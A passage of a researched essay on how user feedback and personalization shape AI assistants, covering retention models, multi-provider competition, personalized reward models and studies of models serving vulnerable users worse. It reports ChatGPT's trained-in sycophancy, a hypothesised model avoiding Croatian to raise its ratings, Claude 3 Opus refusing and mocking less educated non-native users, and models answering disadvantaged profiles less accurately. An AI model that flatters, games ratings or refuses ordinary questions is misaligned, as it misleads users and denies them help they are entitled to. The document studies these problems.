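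OpenAI could find out by retraining the same update without one group's ratings, or with each person's ratings given equal total weight, and comparing how sycophantic the resulting models are. Equal weighting would show how much the most frequent raters had contributed. OpenAI has not reported such a comparison.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn't handle the truth about themselves* reports a less official explanation for the flattery. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, claims that people took offence when a chatbot's memory feature showed them unflattering notes about their character, such as a remark about narcissistic tendencies. He says the developers hid the notes and trained the model to flatter, and that it kept flattering people even with memory switched off. If he is right, reactions to a personalization feature changed the shared model, much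 as the Nerdy reward did. However, this is one person's recollection, and OpenAI's two statements do not mention it.

### Did ChatGPT stop speaking Croatian?

*Lost in Translation*, a blog post by the translation company Ciklopea, repeats a story that GPT "stopped speaking Croatian" because users in Croatia had given its replies so many thumbs-down ratings. Ciklopea calls this a popular story from the AI community but names no source, date or model version, so it should be treated as unverified.

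Feedback from one group could in principle change an assistant for others. A thumbs-down does not show what was wrong with a reply. If Croatian replies get many more thumbs-downs than English ones, because the Croatian is worse or Croatian users are stricter, a model can raise its average score by writing better Croatian or by writing less of it. Avoiding the language may be easier to learn. A developer could prevent this by comparing each rating only with others in the same language, so that stricter raters would not put their language at a disadvantage.

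Even if the story were true, it would be an odd example of influence, because the Croatian users' ratings would have changed the assistant a great deal and left those same users worse off.

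## Can poor service drive a group away and make its service worse still?

OPPO's trials with Xiaobu are evidence that the weight a developer gives to some people's clicks can change how other people respond. For one group's early lead to reinforce itself, people who get worse service would also have to use the assistant less, or give it less feedback, and the next version would have to fit them even less well as a result.

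Much of the theory builds on a model by Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. One of their examples is a speech recogniser that often mishears people with a minority accent. Some of those people give up, the developer retrains on the speech of whoever remains, and the recogniser gets worse at the accent. For each group, the model is:

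next users = current users × retention(loss) + new arrivals

Loss measures how badly the system serves the group. Retention, the fraction of the group that stays for the next round, falls as loss rises. After every round the developer refits the system to minimise the average loss of its current users. A small group has little effect on that average, so its loss can be high while the average is low. Hashimoto and colleagues call this representation disparity, and they call its growth over time disparity amplification.

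Even groups that start out equal can diverge. In one simulation, two groups, each with 1,000 users, started with a classifier that was about equally accurate for both. Chance errors drove away slightly more of one group, and the next classifier favored the other. After 500 rounds, almost no data came from the first group.

### Two groups and one style of letter

Suppose that, on a scale from −1 (very friendly) to +1 (very formal), some users want letters at −1 and others want them at +1, but the assistant writes every letter at the same point. A user's loss is the squared distance between that point and their ideal. Average loss is lowest at the average of the users' ideals, which is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 if 55% of users want formality. Formal users then have a loss of 0.9² = 0.81, and friendly users 1.1² = 1.21.

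Suppose the share of each group that stays for the next round is exp(−c × loss), where c measures how readily people leave. At c = 1, 44% of the formal users stay but only 30% of the friendly ones. Equal numbers of newcomers then join each group. If the total number of users started at the level where arrivals balance departures, formal users now make up 55.5% of the total, and their lead has grown from 10 percentage points to 10.9.

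While the lead is small, each round multiplies it by about:

(1 + 2c) × exp(−c)

When the groups are equal, exp(−c) is the fraction of users who stay. Newcomers arrive in equal numbers, so only the users who stay carry a lead forward. The 1 represents the lead they already had, and the 2c represents what better service adds to it.

At c = 1, a small lead grows by a factor of about 1.10 each round, so it doubles in seven rounds. Hashimoto and colleagues analyzed this case and also found that the slightest disturbance makes equal groups increasingly unequal. Apart from equal groups, the only resting points are those where the model gives one group exactly what it wants.

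As people leave more readily, the lead grows faster only up to a point. The growth factor peaks at 1.21 when c is 0.5 and falls below 1 once c exceeds about 1.26, where only 28% of users stay. The lead then shrinks because so few users remain that equal arrivals outweigh it. At c = 2, a small lead shrinks by about a third every round.

This correction depends on equal numbers of newcomers arriving from each group. If people join because their friends or colleagues recommend the assistant, newcomers will resemble the existing users. If each group's share of newcomers matches its share of current users, the factor becomes 1 + 2c × exp(−c), which is always above 1. It is 1.74 at c = 1 and 1.54 at c = 2. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes such a loop, in which the current population influences who joins and a balanced population settles into an unequal mix.

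An established lead can also survive where a small one would disappear. Suppose c = 2 again, each group gains 1,000 newcomers per round, and there are already 10,000 formal users and 1,000 friendly ones. The letters are so formal that 94% of formal users stay and nearly all the friendly ones leave. The formal share rises from 90.9% to 91.2%, even though both groups gain the same number of newcomers.

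If loss is the distance from a user's ideal instead of the squared distance, the best single point jumps to the larger group's ideal as soon as that group has a majority. This resembles the preference collapse that a 51/49 split can cause without a penalty. Hashimoto and colleagues found that no retention function can keep the groups equal with this loss.

### Moving each letter halfway

Now suppose the assistant knows every user's taste and moves each letter halfway from the shared point to that user's ideal. All the distances halve, so every loss falls to a quarter. The worst possible loss, which a friendly user suffers when the shared model is completely formal, drops from 4 to 1.

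Quartering the losses has the same effect as quartering c. At c = 1, this raises the growth factor from 1.10 to 1.17, because many more people stay and maintain the lead. In the table, both versions start with 55% formal users and a total number of users at which arrivals balance departures.

| Rounds | Formal share, same letter for all | Friendly users retained | Formal share, moved halfway | Friendly users retained |
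|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 30% | 55% | 74% |
| 10 | 63% | 21% | 70% | 61% |
| 20 | 77% | 10% | 87% | 47% |
| 30 | 88% | 4% | 92% | 43% |

A group can lose influence faster and still get better service. When letters move halfway, the formal majority grows faster, but friendly users are much better off. Even if the shared model becomes entirely formal, their loss is 1, no worse than everyone's loss under the untailored assistant when the groups were equal.

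Stronger tailoring also slows the growth of the lead. If letters move more than about 65% of the way, the factor falls back below 1.10, and at 90% it is only 1.01. This assumes the assistant knows everyone's taste equally well, which is unlikely for people who have barely used it.

### Training for the people with the highest loss

Hashimoto and colleagues proposed distributionally robust training as a remedy. The developer minimises the highest average loss that could result if the mix of users were different, within set limits, rather than the average loss on the existing data. In practice, training ignores examples whose loss is below a threshold and, for the rest, minimises the average squared amount by which the loss exceeds that threshold.

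For example, 90% of users might want friendly letters (−1) and 10% formal ones (+1), with the loss being the distance between the letter a user gets and the one they want. Ordinary training puts every letter at −1, which leaves the formal users with a loss of 2. With a threshold of 0.9, the robust method puts the letters at −0.08, so friendly users have a loss of 0.92 and formal users a loss of 1.08. A threshold of 0.5 puts the letters at −0.4, which is closer to what the majority wants.

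The developer only has to decide how small a group to protect, without knowing or guessing who belongs to which group. The threshold follows from that size and the data. The method guarantees that no group of at least that size has an average loss above the quantity that training minimises. In the simulation with two equal groups, ordinary training usually ruined accuracy for one of them after about 300 rounds, while robust training kept it at about 80%.

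The drawback of robust training is that it would also give extra weight to people whose loss is high for reasons other than belonging to a neglected group. Someone who gives every reply a thumbs-down, or submits nonsense corrections as a prank, looks much like a user whom the assistant serves badly. Traditional statistical methods, by contrast, are designed to discard such outliers. Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether any method can both protect unknown groups and resist bad data. They consider their own method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans or university admissions, where the people with the highest loss may not be those who have suffered discrimination.

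### An experiment with autocomplete

The same team tested the idea on software that suggests the next word as people type. They trained simple language models on 366,361 tweets, with the share written in African-American English set at 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90%, and made an ordinary and a robust version for each mixture. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then used one of the models to help them retype ten tweets, either all in African-American English or all in standard American English. Afterwards they rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system.

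Hashimoto and colleagues used 1,000 responses, 50 for each combination of model and dialect, to estimate how satisfaction and retention depend on a dialect's share of the data. They then fed those estimates into their model. With robust training, median satisfaction for the minority dialect rose from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85, with a slight loss for the majority.

Small differences in retention can lead to large differences in group size. If arrivals are constant, a group's size settles at arrivals / (1 − retention). A group with a retention of 0.70 would level off at 3.3 times its arrivals per period, while one with 0.85 would level off at 6.7 times, or twice the size.

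However, the retention figures come from answers to a survey question, not from people actually leaving or coming back, and the rounds of retraining were simulated. The team also assigned workers to a dialect regardless of which one they spoke. The workers' comments suggest that they valued help with slang more than help with common words. People who really write in the dialect might not share that preference.

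### When a fairness rule looks at the wrong thing

A company that notices a group leaving might impose a rule to treat groups equally. In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) studied the effects of several common such rules over time, using a similar model with two groups and a system that makes yes-or-no decisions.

Their main result applies when a rise in one group's share of users increases that group's retention and lowers the other's. If the groups start in proportion to their arrivals and the total is growing, any change in their shares then continues in the same direction. A developer can satisfy a fairness rule in every round without stopping this change, because the rule may equalise something that isn't the reason people leave. For example, if users leave because of wrong answers but the company only equalises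 how often the assistant refuses each group's requests, the group that gets more wrong answers keeps shrinking as a share of users.

A rule works better if it equalises whatever makes people stay or leave. The developer should equalise error rates if people leave because of errors, or rejection rates if they leave because a lender rejects them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that companies rarely know exactly why people leave.

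The gap between two groups can keep widening but slow down, and the smaller group need not disappear. In the letter example at c = 3, if formal users make up 55% of all arrivals, their lead grows from 10 points to about 15 and then stops growing. In this model, the outcome depends heavily on how strongly people respond to poor service and whether newcomers restore the balance.

### When people can switch to another assistant

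A user who leaves ChatGPT may move to Claude or Gemini. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) models groups that divide their time among several providers, each of which keeps retraining on its current users. When users move towards providers that serve them better, and each provider reduces the average loss of its current users, the total loss across all users never rises from one round to the next.

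Except in finely balanced cases, each group uses a single provider in the stable outcomes. With two assistants, the friendly and formal users could each get one that writes exactly the letters they want. The same feedback that drives a group away from one assistant would improve the service that group gets from the other. A company that looked only at its own data would see a group disappear, even though those users might be happier elsewhere.

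Competition between providers can sort users poorly. Suppose three groups have ideals at 0, 1 and 4 and make up 45%, 45% and 10% of users. The best arrangement for two providers is to put one at 0.5 for the two large groups and the other at 4 for the small one, whose loss is then zero. But another arrangement, in which one provider serves only the first group and the other serves the remaining two at about 1.5, is also stable, because neither provider gains by adjusting its model slightly and no group gains by switching. The small group's loss is then 6.0, and the average loss across all users is more than three times that of the best arrangement.

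Dean and colleagues also simulated 50 groups and kept adding providers. Total loss fell, but some groups ended up worse off. Even the arrangement with the lowest total loss can serve a very small group extremely badly, because the group's members hardly affect the total.

People also choose assistants for reasons other than quality. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) represents this with a number between 0 and 1. At 0, users pick whichever provider serves them best, and at 1 they stick to a fixed preference regardless of quality. Someone who always uses the assistant that came with their phone is close to 1. Poor service would not drive that person away, so the loop of departures and worsening service could not start among such users.

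In most of these models, people's tastes stay fixed, but users might come to like formality after years with a formal assistant. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets preferences change along with the model, but treats all users as one population and leaves groups with different preferences to future work.

### How a bad reply affects later use

The models assume that people respond to quality. In *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, Xiu, Cheng and colleagues at Apple (2023) measured the strength of that response. They sampled about 14,000 English-speaking smartphone users in the United States who had spoken to a voice assistant during two weeks in August 2021. Reviewers judged one reply per person and found about 80% of them helpful. The researchers compared how soon people used the assistant again after a helpful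 or an unhelpful reply, adjusting for device, type of request, time of day and earlier activity.

The effect was largest about 24 hours later, when people who had received an unhelpful reply were 3.2 percentage points less likely to have returned. The difference was consistently significant from 8 to 65 hours after the reply, but no longer significant after about a week. Xiu and colleagues suggest that people have largely forgotten the failure by then.

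This supports the third link, from service to use, but the effect is small. Suppose an assistant fails one group 30% of the time and another 20%. If each failure lowers next-day return by 3.2 points, the groups' average return rates differ by only 0.3 points. Repeated failures could do more damage than this, particularly if someone decides that the assistant can't handle a whole type of task. The study covered only one reply per person, so it could not measure the effect of repeated failures. Apple also did not assign bad replies at random, so people with difficult requests may have been less likely to return anyway.

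The same paper followed 5,000 users over six months and compared new users with established ones. It measured how unusual their requests were by perplexity, which is higher when the wording is harder for a language model to predict. "What is the weather" scores 3.3, and "How tall will the snow get tonight" scores 27.6. In the first month, the average perplexity of requests was 30% higher for new users than for established ones, but the difference gradually disappeared.

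This may be because some newcomers learned to ask in the way the assistant understood, while others gave up. Requests from people who were active for 30 days or less had an average perplexity of 10.6, compared with 7.5 for those who stayed longer. The assistant was nearly three times as likely to fail on requests with high perplexity. If the developer trains or tests the next version on ordinary logs, the data will include few of the failed requests that drove people away.

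This is close to the loop that Hashimoto and colleagues described, but the study does not show whether retraining then made the service worse. It also compares people by how they phrase requests. Non-native speakers or older people might use less typical wording, but the study did not check. The assistant dates from 2021 and 2022, when unusual wording caused voice assistants to fail far more often than it causes today's chatbots to fail.

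Variety seems to have the opposite association in more recent chatbot logs. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) measured the textual distance between each user's first few messages. Each increase of 0.01 was associated with 4–6% more days of use. The two results do not contradict each other, because a person can phrase requests in several ways without any of them being unusual. Experimenting may help people find out what the chatbot is good for, or people who already intend to use it a lot may experiment more.

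When dissatisfied users leave, surveys of the remaining users also overstate satisfaction. Xiu and colleagues calculate that if 60% of users are satisfied and dissatisfied users are 30 points less likely to return, a survey of active users will show 68% satisfaction. But the largest difference they measured was 3.2 points, for which the same formula gives 60.8%, an error too small for most companies to notice.

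*State of AI* (2026) studied usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. It found that most groups of new users drifted away from a model while a few early groups stayed, but that for some models, users who had left came back. The study does not break these patterns down by country, language or experience, so it cannot show whether badly served groups are among those who return.

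### People who stay but switch to English

Someone who gets poor answers in their own language may switch to another language and keep using the assistant. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) examined 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. In Asia and Africa, the share of users who mainly used English was larger than the estimated share of the population that speaks it. In Europe and the Americas, English was generally less common in conversations than in the population.

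They also compared how often people used each language with how well 15 language models did in that language on a multilingual knowledge test. Languages with scores below about 65% were rarely used, typically less than a hundredth as often as English. Above that level, use tended to rise with the score. African languages were almost absent from the conversations, and the five in the test averaged 41%, compared with 65% for languages of Europe and the Americas.

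This fits the idea that people avoid languages that an assistant handles badly. It would also mean that a language can lose influence share while its speakers keep using the assistant. If the tenant in Nairobi gives up on Swahili and writes in English, the developer still gets the complaint about the letter but learns nothing about how the assistant writes Swahili. Retention figures by country would not show this loss of Swahili feedback, because the tenant still uses the assistant.

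The study is descriptive, and other causes could produce the same pattern. The first people in a country to adopt a chatbot may be those who already work or study in English. Daepp and Slaughter also excluded anyone with fewer than five conversations, so the data leave out people who tried their own language once or twice, got nonsense and left.

### Did better Japanese bring in more users?

A sudden improvement in one language is a better test, since use should rise more there than elsewhere. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) presents Japan as such a case. On a test of general knowledge, accuracy in Japanese rose from about 50% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to about 80% with GPT-4o, going from 20 points behind English to 9. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English. The share of working-age people in Japan who used generative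 AI rose by 3.4 points in the first quarter of 2026.

Microsoft calls this more than three times the global average, but its own figure for the world is a rise of 1.5 points, so the ratio is about 2.3. The report also lists other possible causes, including new national policies and a wider choice of AI products. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, several months before the quarter began, so any effect of its better Japanese would have been delayed.

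Comparison with other countries weakens the case further. In the same quarter, use rose by 3.8 points in Ireland, where most people could already use an assistant in their first language. Japan's rise was larger relative to its starting level, so the comparison depends on whether growth is measured in absolute or relative terms. Microsoft reports a similar surge in South Korea after the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than its predecessors. This second example strengthens the case, but Japan and South Korea both have rich, well-connected populations and governments that promote AI.

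Daepp and Slaughter suggest treating the release of an improved model as a natural experiment. Researchers could compare languages that improved a lot with languages that barely improved, before and after the same release. If use rose mainly in the first group, a general surge of interest in AI could not explain it. To test the whole loop, researchers would also need to check whether the extra users' feedback improved the next model in those languages.

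Even if better Japanese did bring in more users, as the third link requires, this would be an odd example of cumulative advantage, because it would have helped a group that was behind catch up. Japanese had been behind English, and developers improved it anyway, perhaps because Japan is a large and wealthy market. Less wealthy language communities may not get the same attention. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI use in countries whose main language has little text online would be about a fifth higher without that disadvantage, but it found no significant change in the gap from 2024 to 2025.

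### Popular and niche programming languages

A loop might show up sooner in programming, because programmers can switch programming languages more easily than most people can switch the language they speak. If assistants write better Python than Erlang, an older language used in telecommunications, more programmers may choose Python. They then publish more Python code, which the next generation of models trains on. The structure is the same, but this loop runs through public code as well as user feedback.

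Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models write code in nine programming languages in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*. They gave five models 3,011 problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website that checks answers automatically, and counted how often the first attempt passed. The table shows the results for three of the models.

| Language | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
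|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 62.9% | 67.9% | 79.8% |
| Java | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.4% |
| C | 47.1% | 58.6% | 67.8% |
| Go | 55.9% | 50.2% | 76.8% |
| Rust | 50.4% | 51.8% | 71.2% |
| Racket | 11.1% | 17.1% | 20.8% |
| Erlang | 0.0% | 1.3% | 24.3% |

The gap between Python and the two niche languages, Racket and Erlang, is very large. Most of the failures in the niche languages were code that would not compile. Coding tools that can run a compiler and read its error messages may be able to repair some of this code, but niche technology was still at a disadvantage when Gu and colleagues passed error messages back to the assistant. In these tasks, projects built with mainstream tools typically worked after one or two rounds of correction, while those built with niche tools often needed five to ten.

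Large gaps do not always grow. Python's lead over Racket shrank from 51.9 points with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 50.8 with its successor, while Python's lead over Erlang grew from 62.9 to 66.7. A language's popularity does not explain all the differences. DeepSeek-V3 wrote better Rust than C, although GitHub, the main website for sharing code, had slightly fewer popular projects in Rust.

Gu and colleagues infer, but did not measure, that programmers change languages because of the help they get from AI. They call it an open question how much AI adds to the advantages popular languages already had. Their popularity figures are not evidence that good AI support decides whether a language grows or declines. Over five years, Go and Rust grew rapidly while Java and C gradually declined, although most of the five models wrote better Java than Go or Rust. AI assistants were not yet common for part of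 that period, so the effect could still appear later.

A direct test would follow programmers as they start new projects. Suppose a model release made assistants much better at one language than at another. If people who use assistants then moved to the improved language faster than people who don't, that would strongly support the third link. Support for the fourth link would require the same pattern over several releases, with each new model also bringing larger improvements in the language that had gained users.

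## Does tailoring an assistant to each user narrow the gap or widen it?

An assistant that writes the same kind of letter for everyone can move towards one group's taste only by moving away from another's. Personalization eases this trade-off, because the assistant can write friendly letters for some users and formal ones for others. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) compares a shared assistant to an off-the-shelf suit, which fits people of average build well, and a personalized one to a bespoke suit. The people whom a shared assistant serves worst should then gain most from personalization. The paper mentions speakers of dialects that current models neglect and people with disabilities as examples.

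An assistant tailors its answers mainly with information from past use, so it has the most information about the people who already use it most. People whose needs are far from the default also have more to correct, and may have to reveal more about themselves to get answers that suit them. An assistant may also give someone worse answers because of what it has learned about who they are.

### Majority and minority, heavy and light users

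Suppose 90% of users want very formal letters (+1 on the earlier scale) and 10% want very friendly ones (−1). The shared model that minimises the average squared distance writes at 0.8. That is 0.2 from the formal users' ideal and 1.8 from the friendly users'. Now let the assistant move each person's letters towards that person's own ideal as feedback comes in, by this fraction of the way:

n / (n + 10)

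Here n is the number of pieces of feedback the person has given. The formula has the same form as Tournesol's. Statisticians use such fractions to blend one person's data with the average for everyone. The 10 represents how noisy the feedback is. The noisier it is, the longer the assistant should rely on the average.

| Pieces of feedback | Formal user's distance from ideal | Friendly user's distance from ideal |
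|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 80 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

If everyone gives the same amount of feedback, tailoring narrows the gap between majority and minority, from 1.6 at the start to 0.8 after each person has given ten pieces. But a friendly user has to give 80 pieces of feedback to get the fit that a formal user has on the first day.

Tailoring also opens a gap between heavy and light users who want the same thing. Suppose two friendly users start at 1.8. If one gives 80 pieces of feedback and the other gives two, they end up at 0.2 and 1.5. Neither is worse off, but they are now 1.3 apart.

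The hardest case is a light user with an unusual taste, such as the tenant in Nairobi. Compared with a heavy user who likes formality, this person goes from 1.8 against 0.2 to 1.5 against 0.02. The absolute gap shrinks slightly, while the ratio rises from 9 to about 68. (The half-tailored letters in the retention model avoided this problem, because that example assumed the assistant knew everyone's taste equally well.)

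### Borrowing from other users

A few dozen comparisons are far too few to train a separate reward model for one person, so personalized reward models reuse what they learn from everybody. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, study methods that work like SharedRep-RLHF, but with weights for each user instead of each group:

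score for user u = w_u1 × trait 1 + w_u2 × trait 2 + ...

Here w stands for the user's personal weights. If the traits were formality and length, weights of −2 and 1 would describe someone who dislikes formal letters and likes long ones. The underlying model in these experiments represents each reply with 4,096 numbers, so using eight shared traits means estimating eight weights for each new user instead of 4,096.

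The traits come from pooled comparisons, in which people count in proportion to the data they supply. A group's influence share therefore still helps determine which traits a personalized system has. Suppose 1% of users want a letter to ask after the landlord's family before it mentions the roof. That preference explains very little of the data, so training may use all eight traits for more common disagreements. If it does, no choice of weights can produce the letter these users want.

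Adding traits helps only if there is enough data to learn them, because a more flexible model can also memorise random choices. LoRe, an earlier method of this kind, correctly predicted 99.5% of the comparisons it had trained on but only about 61% of new ones.

The form of the weights can also exclude people. LoRe does not allow negative weights, so with a single trait it can only represent users as liking more of that trait. Eldagla and colleagues tested this on 60 invented users who often wanted opposite things. With one trait, LoRe predicted their choices 51% of the time, about as well as a coin toss. The new method, which allows negative weights, reached 89%, as did LoRe once it had a second trait.

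Developers can also sort users into types and use data from similar people to tailor the assistant to each user. *P-GenRM* (2026) tested a personalized reward model with different numbers of user types.

| Number of types | Accuracy, Chatbot Arena data | Accuracy, PRISM data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 25 | 73.2% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 74.3% | 67.5% |
| 125 | 73.5% | 67.2% |

The best results came with 50 types, although the differences on the Chatbot Arena data are within the margin of error. Rare kinds of users are hard to serve with either few types or many, because the system groups them with people who want something else when there are few, and has hardly any members of their type to learn from when there are many.

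### How much history does tailoring need?

Few studies report results by how much history each user has, and those that do disagree. On the Chatbot Arena data, *P-GenRM* reports accuracy of 59.8% with one past choice per user, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. If that holds more widely, the gap between light and heavy users closes after very little use. But the test started at one choice, so it does not show whether tailoring to a single choice is better or worse for the user than no tailoring.

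Eldagla and colleagues made that comparison and found no benefit from personalization. Their model has one part for the whole population and another for each user, so they could test it with the personal part switched off. They used real people's choices between chatbot replies from two datasets, Community Alignment and PRISM. The Community Alignment sample had 200 users with a median of 225 comparisons each, while PRISM had 1,029 users with far fewer comparisons per person. On Community Alignment, switching off the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Personalization did not help even when they restricted the test to people with at least 250 comparisons.

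The researchers then treated 60 people as newcomers and fitted a personal component for each from 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons. Adding it never improved accuracy over using the population's taste alone, and with five comparisons it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. The loss is small, but it shows that tailoring can leave a newcomer worse off, because the system treats a few chance choices as evidence of taste.

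A method that cannot find personal tastes would give the same result, so the team tested theirs by planting an artificial preference in the PRISM data. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method can find a strong personal taste in that much data. It could still have missed weaker tastes, or tastes that the model represents differently. Other published results for LoRe look better than the ones here, but Eldagla and colleagues contacted its developers and report that a bug in the released code affected those published results.

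The study also provides little evidence about the people most at risk of a poor fit. Its Community Alignment sample included only English conversations and only users with at least 50 usable comparisons, so it excluded real light users. The study simulated newcomers by hiding heavy users' histories.

An assistant can be tailored to a user without labelled choices. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) built profiles from users' content instead, and performed about as well as a method that fits a reward model to each user's labelled choices. The strongest method that used such choices was only slightly better. Building profiles from content helps someone who has written a lot but never rated anything, but not someone who has just opened an account and has neither kind of data.

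### Two experiments with real people

Much research on tailoring uses language models to play the users. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, instead went back to the people who had supplied the PRISM data two years earlier, and 530 of them, from 52 countries, took part. Each talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- an ordinary Llama model
- a version trained on the pooled ratings of all PRISM participants
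- a version that also had a component trained on that participant's own ratings
- a version that received a written description of the participant.

People preferred both trained versions to the other two, but the personal component added only a marginal gain over the pooled ratings. With this technique, then, tailoring to individuals could do little to narrow or widen the gap, and training on a varied group of people mattered more.

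Part of the preference may not reflect better help, because training on ratings made the models wordier, more sycophantic and more inclined to build a relationship with the user, and people favor these traits in short tests. Every participant had also already supplied ratings, so none were new to the system. For users it has no ratings from, the personalized model uses a generic profile based on what its training users had in common, so newcomers with unusual tastes are no better off than they would be without tailoring.

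In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigned people to one of three versions of an assistant and asked them to talk to it about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered nothing between sessions, another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and the third received a summary of a long questionnaire about the participant's life and personality. The analysis covers the 992 people who completed all five days and passed at least one attention check.

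Most of the change came from repeated use alone. Participants found the assistant more competent and useful with each session, by about 0.14 points a day on the study's scales, and felt closer to it. The increases were no faster with personalization, even though people clearly noticed it. A company that compared its users before and after a week with a new memory feature could easily attribute to the feature a change that would have happened without it.

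If people use an assistant more once they think more highly of it, repeated exposure could help a heavy user's lead grow even if the assistant doesn't serve them any better. The experiment cannot show this because everyone had the same number of sessions.

After the first session, people in both personalized groups were less willing to take the assistant's advice than people in the control group. In the memory group, the assistant had no information about them yet but had already been instructed to personalize. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that those instructions may explain the difference. An assistant instructed to personalize before it has any information about new users may therefore give them a worse first impression than one without such instructions.

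The questionnaire is one way to make up for the lack of data, but the median participant took 26 minutes to complete it and was paid to do so. Unpaid users would probably skip most of it, especially those not yet sure the assistant is worth the effort. In this study, the extra information also did not make the assistant seem more useful.

Akbulut and colleagues do not report whether these effects differed by age, education or country. About two thirds of participants had a university degree, so the study is a weak test for people with little schooling anyway.

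### Who does the correcting?

The friendly user who needs 80 pieces of feedback is an example of what Cha (2026) calls an asymmetry of labor. In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha argues that assistants tend to start from the assumptions of rich Western countries. People who share those assumptions have little to correct, while others have to correct the assistant repeatedly, often without knowing whether their corrections will have any effect. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues raise the same concern and add that feedback can become unpaid work for the company.

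Correcting the assistant can also require users to give up privacy. To get a suitable letter, the tenant may have to explain where they live, what counts as rude there and how well they know the landlord. A tenant in London whom the default suits can get a good letter without revealing any of this. Cha describes a dilemma for people from marginalised groups, who can refuse personalization and keep the majority's defaults, or accept it and risk being stereotyped.

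Neither paper measures the extra work. In the DeepMind experiment, the number of personal details people mentioned rose by 0.16 per session in the control group and by 0.25 in the memory group, which hints that memory encourages disclosure. The result was exploratory, and people in the memory group did not report feeling that they had revealed more. If memory does encourage disclosure, people who are comfortable disclosing would get an ever better fit, while those with reason to distrust a large company would not.

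Developers could spare people the work of stating their preferences by guessing them from behaviour. But participants in *PRISM-X* viewed methods that ask for preferences openly more favourably than methods that infer them from chat history or demographics. Cha proposes sharing the work by letting users adopt, change or reject corrections that others with similar experiences have already written.

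Tailoring might keep the default from improving. If the tenant complains once about the stiff tone and the assistant stores the correction, the tenant has no reason to complain again, and the developer sees one complaint instead of the twenty that an assistant without memory would have drawn. The next person in Nairobi still gets a letter that reads like a solicitor's and has to make the same correction. Tailoring could therefore help a group's established users while leaving its newcomers with a poor default. A developer can avoid this by treating the corrections that many people in one place have stored as evidence about the shared model.

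### When a profile leads to worse answers

Tailoring can do more harm than misjudging someone's taste, because a profile can also affect answers that should be the same for everyone. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave three models 1,817 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the person asking. They varied the person's education, command of English and country, and compared the answers with those the models gave without a biography.

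On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, all three models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small Llama 3 8B) were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. The pattern was weaker on science exam questions, where GPT-4's drop for less educated users could have been due to chance. Accuracy fell most for people with both traits.

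Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer nearly 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when the prompt included no user biography. Its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking 44% of the time. The other two models refused these users no more often than other users.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that preference learning is partly to blame. Raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, which would train a model to give less educated people the answers they expect. The experiment did not test this explanation. The team also concedes that people rarely introduce themselves with a biography, and that the model-written biographies it used were caricatures. But the set-up is less artificial for assistants with a memory feature, which can add a description of the user to every question.

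After the team spoke at a conference in January 2026, the MIT News article *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users* described the results as being about "state-of-the-art AI chatbots", although developers had already replaced all three models. Researchers have since looked for similar effects in newer models, but with different tests.

*The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, on questions about what a person in a given situation would feel. Human reviewers had removed questions whose answers might reasonably depend on the user's background. The models answered the remaining 33 questions with no memory, with a memory describing a privileged user, and with a memory describing a disadvantaged user.

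| Model | No memory | Privileged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.8% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6% | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, having any profile in memory did far more damage than having the "wrong" one. Six of the 15 models did significantly better for the privileged user, and one, Qwen2.5 7B, did better for the disadvantaged user. The problem also seems partly fixable. Fang and colleagues trained two small models on 500 examples that rewarded ignoring irrelevant personal details. In one model, the gap between the two kinds of user fell from 1.7 points to 0.4. In the other, a 5.5-point advantage for the privileged user became a 2.3-point advantage for the disadvantaged user. Both models followed instructions slightly less well after the training.

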